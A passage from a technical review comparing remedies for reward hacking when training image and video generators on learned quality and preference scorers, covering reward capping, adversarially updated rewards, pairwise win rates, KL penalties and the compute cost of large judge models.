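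In the invented sharpness example, the rated photographs had scores spread evenly from 0.17 to 1.17, which gives $T = 0.92$ and $\eta = 0.25$. The slope of the raw score is 1 throughout.

| Sharpness | True quality | Raw score | Slope of the capped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.17 | 0.01 |

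With the cap, going from sharpness 1 to sharpness 2, which destroys the picture, raises the reward by about 0.08 instead of 1. But the slope never becomes negative, so the ruined picture still scores slightly higher. The cap works best alongside something that pulls the generator back, such as a KL penalty, which can outweigh the reward gradient once the reward has flattened. On its own, the cap may help less than the table suggests, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales its steps and can partly cancel a uniform shrinking of the gradient.

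Standard GRPO would cancel the cap's effect more directly, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Above the target, the capped scores in a group differ very little, so this division magnifies the differences again. Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed number, which they estimate at the start of each training stage.

A cruder option is to round the scores. If a developer rounds MUSIQ to the nearest 5, images that score 70.1 and 70.4 both become 70 and get equal advantages. Images that score 72.4 and 72.6 become 70 and 75, so a few trivial differences still count as 5 points. Rounding also doesn't limit how high the score can go.

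Weng and colleagues used small classifiers as rewards instead of a quality model. They trained the classifiers to recognize an oil painting, a faded vintage photograph, a muscular person or Japanese-style animation. For animation, they trained Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) by reward backpropagation, with and without the cap. The first column of results below comes from a separate classifier. VideoScore2 automatically scores quality, physical consistency and match with the prompt.

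| Version | Strength of animation style | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic quality | VideoScore2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3 | 0.212 | 0.666 | 3.88 |
| Raw reward | 69.5 | 0.120 | 0.636 | 3.91 |
| Capped reward | 68.7 | 0.145 | 0.643 | 4.00 |

The cap kept about 90% of the style gain, and the other scores were slightly better than with the raw reward. But the share of videos that counted as dynamic still fell by almost a third.

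Even the small advantage over the raw reward is uncertain. According to an appendix, the capped version's reported dynamic degree and aesthetic quality are each the best value among six checkpoints. The paper does not say whether the raw-reward version's values were chosen the same way, and no people judged the videos.

The GRPO version looks better. Compared with ordinary GRPO on the smaller Wan2.1, it raised style strength from 67.2 to 71.7 and dynamic degree from 0.145 to 0.280. But it combined the cap and fixed divisor with a target that rises in stages and new weights for the denoising steps, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

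The team also changed how they trained the reward model. They generated pairs of pictures from the same prompt and starting noise, one with a request for the attribute and one without, and used them to find real training pictures that resemble the generator's output. They then added real pictures with similar content that lacked the attribute, so that the classifier could not rely on subject matter. A quality model could be retrained similarly, with well-sharpened and over-sharpened versions of the same scene. This would test its response to sharpness while keeping the composition the same.

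The outcome is hard to judge from Q-Align, which was used only as a held-out metric. Its technical quality score for the oil paintings fell from 4.42 before training to 3.91 with a reward trained on ordinary data, and to 4.04 with the improved data. For faded photographs, the figures were 4.45, 3.88 and 4.06. A faded photograph is supposed to have weak contrast, so some of the fall is what the user asked for, but Q-Align's score can't show how much because the model doesn't receive the prompt.

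The same paper reports a more informative check using neutral prompts, which do not ask for the attribute. With the raw reward, the animation style leaked into these videos and raised the separate classifier's output by 0.034, compared with 0.010 under the cap. Developers who train on a quality model could adapt this test by requesting fog, film grain or a simple pencil sketch and checking whether the images come out crisp and richly detailed anyway.

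### Rewards that learn from reference pictures

A fixed reward never finds out what the generator is doing to it. *The Image as Its Own Reward* lets the reward model learn during training, as the second network in a GAN does. Reference pictures $x_r$ serve as good examples and the generator's current pictures $x_g$ as bad ones, and the reward model minimizes

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - R(x_g))\big]$$

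The score that minimizes this loss, if the model is flexible enough, is

$$R(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities of the picture among the references and among the generator's outputs. Suppose an over-sharpened style makes up 1% of the references but has grown to 60% of the output. Its reward drops to 0.01/0.61, or about 0.02, while everything else gets about 0.71. The reward for a trick therefore falls as the generator overuses it, which neither a fixed quality model nor a cap can achieve.

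The method, Adv-GRPO, combines this with GRPO. When the reward is PickScore, the team retrains only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, and only when the generator's average score exceeds that of the references, which they treat as a sign of possible hacking. The same check would be a useful alarm for a quality model. If a generator's portraits score higher on MUSIQ than a set of excellent photographs, a developer has good reason to look at the portraits before training further.

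The evidence from human raters is stronger for Adv-GRPO than for most of these remedies. Twelve expert raters compared images for 100 prompts per setting on aesthetics, match with the prompt and quality (including freedom from distortion). With PickScore as the reward, they preferred Adv-GRPO to ordinary GRPO on quality in 70% of comparisons, although the two generators had nearly the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82).

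Adv-GRPO reduced the damage to image quality but did not eliminate it. People preferred the aesthetics of its images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 72.6% of comparisons, but by the paper's own account, training on PickScore still tends to sacrifice image quality.

The best results came from dropping the preference model. The team attached a small layer to DINOv2 and trained it to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. The layer scores the whole picture and a random selection of patches, and the final reward weights the whole-picture score at 0.7 and the patch score at 0.3. Raters preferred the resulting generator to the original in 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics, and it also improved on quality and match with the prompt. It won 93.5% of comparisons on quality against ordinary GRPO with PickScore.

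Another generator, Qwen-Image, made these references, eight for each prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 may have improved largely by learning to imitate a newer model, and the reward may partly measure resemblance to Qwen-Image. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did worse, losing over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality, so the method adds something beyond plain imitation. But it can hardly teach a generator to surpass its references, and a developer needs good references for every kind of picture users might request.

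Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, use a similar reward more cautiously. Their model, GAN-RM, adds a small network to CLIP's image encoder and learns to tell 500 attractive pictures from the generator's output. The 500 come from JourneyDB, a collection of pictures made with the generator Midjourney, so these references are not photographs either. The trained model then scores new pictures, and the top-ranked ones join the training set as further good examples, with a label that shrinks with rank $r$:

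$$y = e^{-\alpha r}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the label falls. This step is somewhat risky because a picture that scored highly by mistake becomes an example of what to reward.

GAN-RM uses its scores to pick the best of several pictures, or to choose a winner and a loser from ten for DPO, rather than training the generator on the scores directly. Each round retrains the reward model against the updated generator. On automatic measures, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL this way did about as well as DPO with a million human preference labels, or better.

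One of those measures is FID, calculated against JourneyDB, which also supplied the good examples. A generator that learned to imitate JourneyDB's style would improve its FID whether or not viewers liked the change. The other measures include the preference models PickScore, HPS and ImageReward. Liu and colleagues also ran a user study.

### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

Pref-GRPO, the method from Wang and colleagues that replaces scores with win rates, compares every pair of images in a group of $G$. The reward of image $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

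$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of wins}}{G-1}$$

The paper argues that win rates avoid the "illusory advantage", in which GRPO magnifies trivial differences. The arithmetic does not support this when the wins come from comparing ordinary scores. A win rate depends only on the order of the scores, so if the scores are evenly spaced, GRPO computes the same advantages from win rates as from the scores themselves, however small the gaps. If a quality model gives crisper images slightly higher scores, the crisper of two otherwise equal images wins every time.

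Win rates limit the influence of a single badly wrong score, because a picture that beats the rest by a wide margin earns no more reward than one that wins narrowly.

A model that compares two images directly may detect differences that separate scores miss. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on FLUX.1-dev in three runs. The first used UnifiedReward to score single images, the second converted the same scores into win rates, and the third used UnifiedReward-Think, which compares images in pairs. UniGenBench and GenEval test how well images follow their prompts.

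| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| Same scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Only 0.7 of the 5.8-point improvement on UniGenBench came from converting scores to win rates, and the rest came with the new judge. Wang and colleagues still consider the conversion the key to stable training, because pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style with UnifiedReward's raw scores and drifted much less with win rates from the same scores. That could be a real benefit of limiting the influence of outliers, but a few curves and example pictures can't establish how large it is.

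The held-out scores are poor evidence that the hacking stopped. Training on the preference model HPSv2 produced severe over-saturation from around step 160, yet the HPSv2-trained generator scored higher than the original on aesthetics (6.20), PickScore and ImageReward.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random errors mostly cancel out, so they are easier to tolerate. A harder test would have reversed the verdict whenever the losing image was more saturated.

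Human annotators checked the benchmark's scoring but did not compare the trained generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored UniGenBench, agreed with the majority of five annotators in 83% of 400 checks on whether an image met a particular requirement. This agreement supports the prompt-following results more than any claim about colour or artifacts.

### Holding the generator back

The KL penalty remains the standard restraint, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* compared it with learning from references.

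| Version of Stable Diffusion 3 | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |

Each column comes from a separate run on that reward. The penalty allowed only about an eighth of the gain in PickScore but two-thirds of the gain in text accuracy. The paper concludes that the penalty is fragile, since a strong one prevents learning and a weak one permits hacking. But it reports only one penalty strength per reward, and because the KL formula is sensitive to $\beta$, a result at one setting is weak evidence about the best setting. A low PickScore also doesn't show that the pictures are worse, since the runs with high PickScores damaged quality too.

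A more basic limitation of a KL penalty is that it penalizes the generator for any move away from its original output, whether the new pictures are better or worse. Learning from references penalizes it only for moving in a direction that the references do not share. But a KL penalty needs no references, and there is some evidence that it helps when the reward includes a quality model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with MANIQA as one of several rewards, the penalty preserved part of the generator's variety.

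Other methods alter the training updates. According to Weng and colleagues, GRPO-Guard regulates the clipping that limits how far GRPO can change the generator in one update, and rebalances the gradients from different denoising steps. This prevents a few denoising steps from dominating, but a reward model's consistent preference for sharpness would still influence the generator. Kim and Sim's flattening of the reward would not prevent this either.

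### What a large judge does to the cost

Several of these remedies add a model with billions of parameters to a reward that was attractive because it was small. Wang and colleagues timed the reward calculation for FLUX.1-dev on four NVIDIA H800 GPUs reserved for it. With groups of 8 images, a training step needed either 32 scores, which took 3 seconds, or 112 pairwise comparisons, which took 7 seconds. With groups of 16, it needed either 64 scores, which took 5 seconds, or 480 comparisons, which took 22 seconds.

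The table converts these times into GPU-hours for 64,000 images, the size of the training run in the earlier estimates. The ArtifactReward figures are estimates based on the same assumptions as before, with about 300 tokens for a 384 × 384 image and 1,400 for a 1024 × 1024 image.

| Scorer | GPU time for 64,000 images |
|---|---|
| LAION predictor, estimated | 3 minutes |
| ArtifactReward, 384 × 384 images, estimated | 1.5 hours |
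| ArtifactReward, 1024 × 1024 images, estimated | 7 hours |
| UnifiedReward scores, groups of 8, measured | 7 hours |
| Pairwise judge, groups of 8, measured | 16 hours |
| Pairwise judge, groups of 16, measured | 24 hours |

A small scorer loses its speed advantage when it is used alongside a judge like these, because the judge takes 30 to 500 times as long. This matters little for a generator as large as FLUX.1-dev, since even the slowest option in the table would add only a few per cent to the roughly 900 GPU-hours of a 1,000-step run.

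Reserving hardware for the judge can cost more than the judge's calculations. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, the judge occupied four GPUs while four others trained the generator. If the judge's GPUs stand idle while the generator makes its images, the developer pays for eight GPUs to get the training speed of four. Using them for other work between requests would recover some of this cost but complicate the system. MUSIQ or the LAION predictor could instead run on the training GPUs, using very little of their memory.

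The remedies that need the least computation keep the small scorer. Capping a score or turning scores into win rates takes almost no computation. The reward model that Weng and colleagues used for images is a six-layer network with perhaps 11 million parameters, and it takes the generator's compressed image as input, so the image doesn't need to be decoded. Learning from references with a frozen DINOv2 requires training only a small layer, but it needs reference images.

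For GAN-RM, generating images took far longer than training on them. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, image generation took 24 hours on four GPUs and training the generator took 2. With SDXL, the times were 32 and 4 hours, so a faster scorer would have saved little time with either model.

ArtifactReward's two answer probabilities are differentiable, but backpropagating the reward through them would take far more memory than reinforcement learning, which Hong and colleagues used instead.

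In photo restoration, a large judge could take up most of the computing time. A developer could reduce that time by running the judge on only a small sample of each batch, or only after the small scorer rates the outputs above good reference photographs. None of these papers tested either approach, and a generator might exploit the small scorer between checks.
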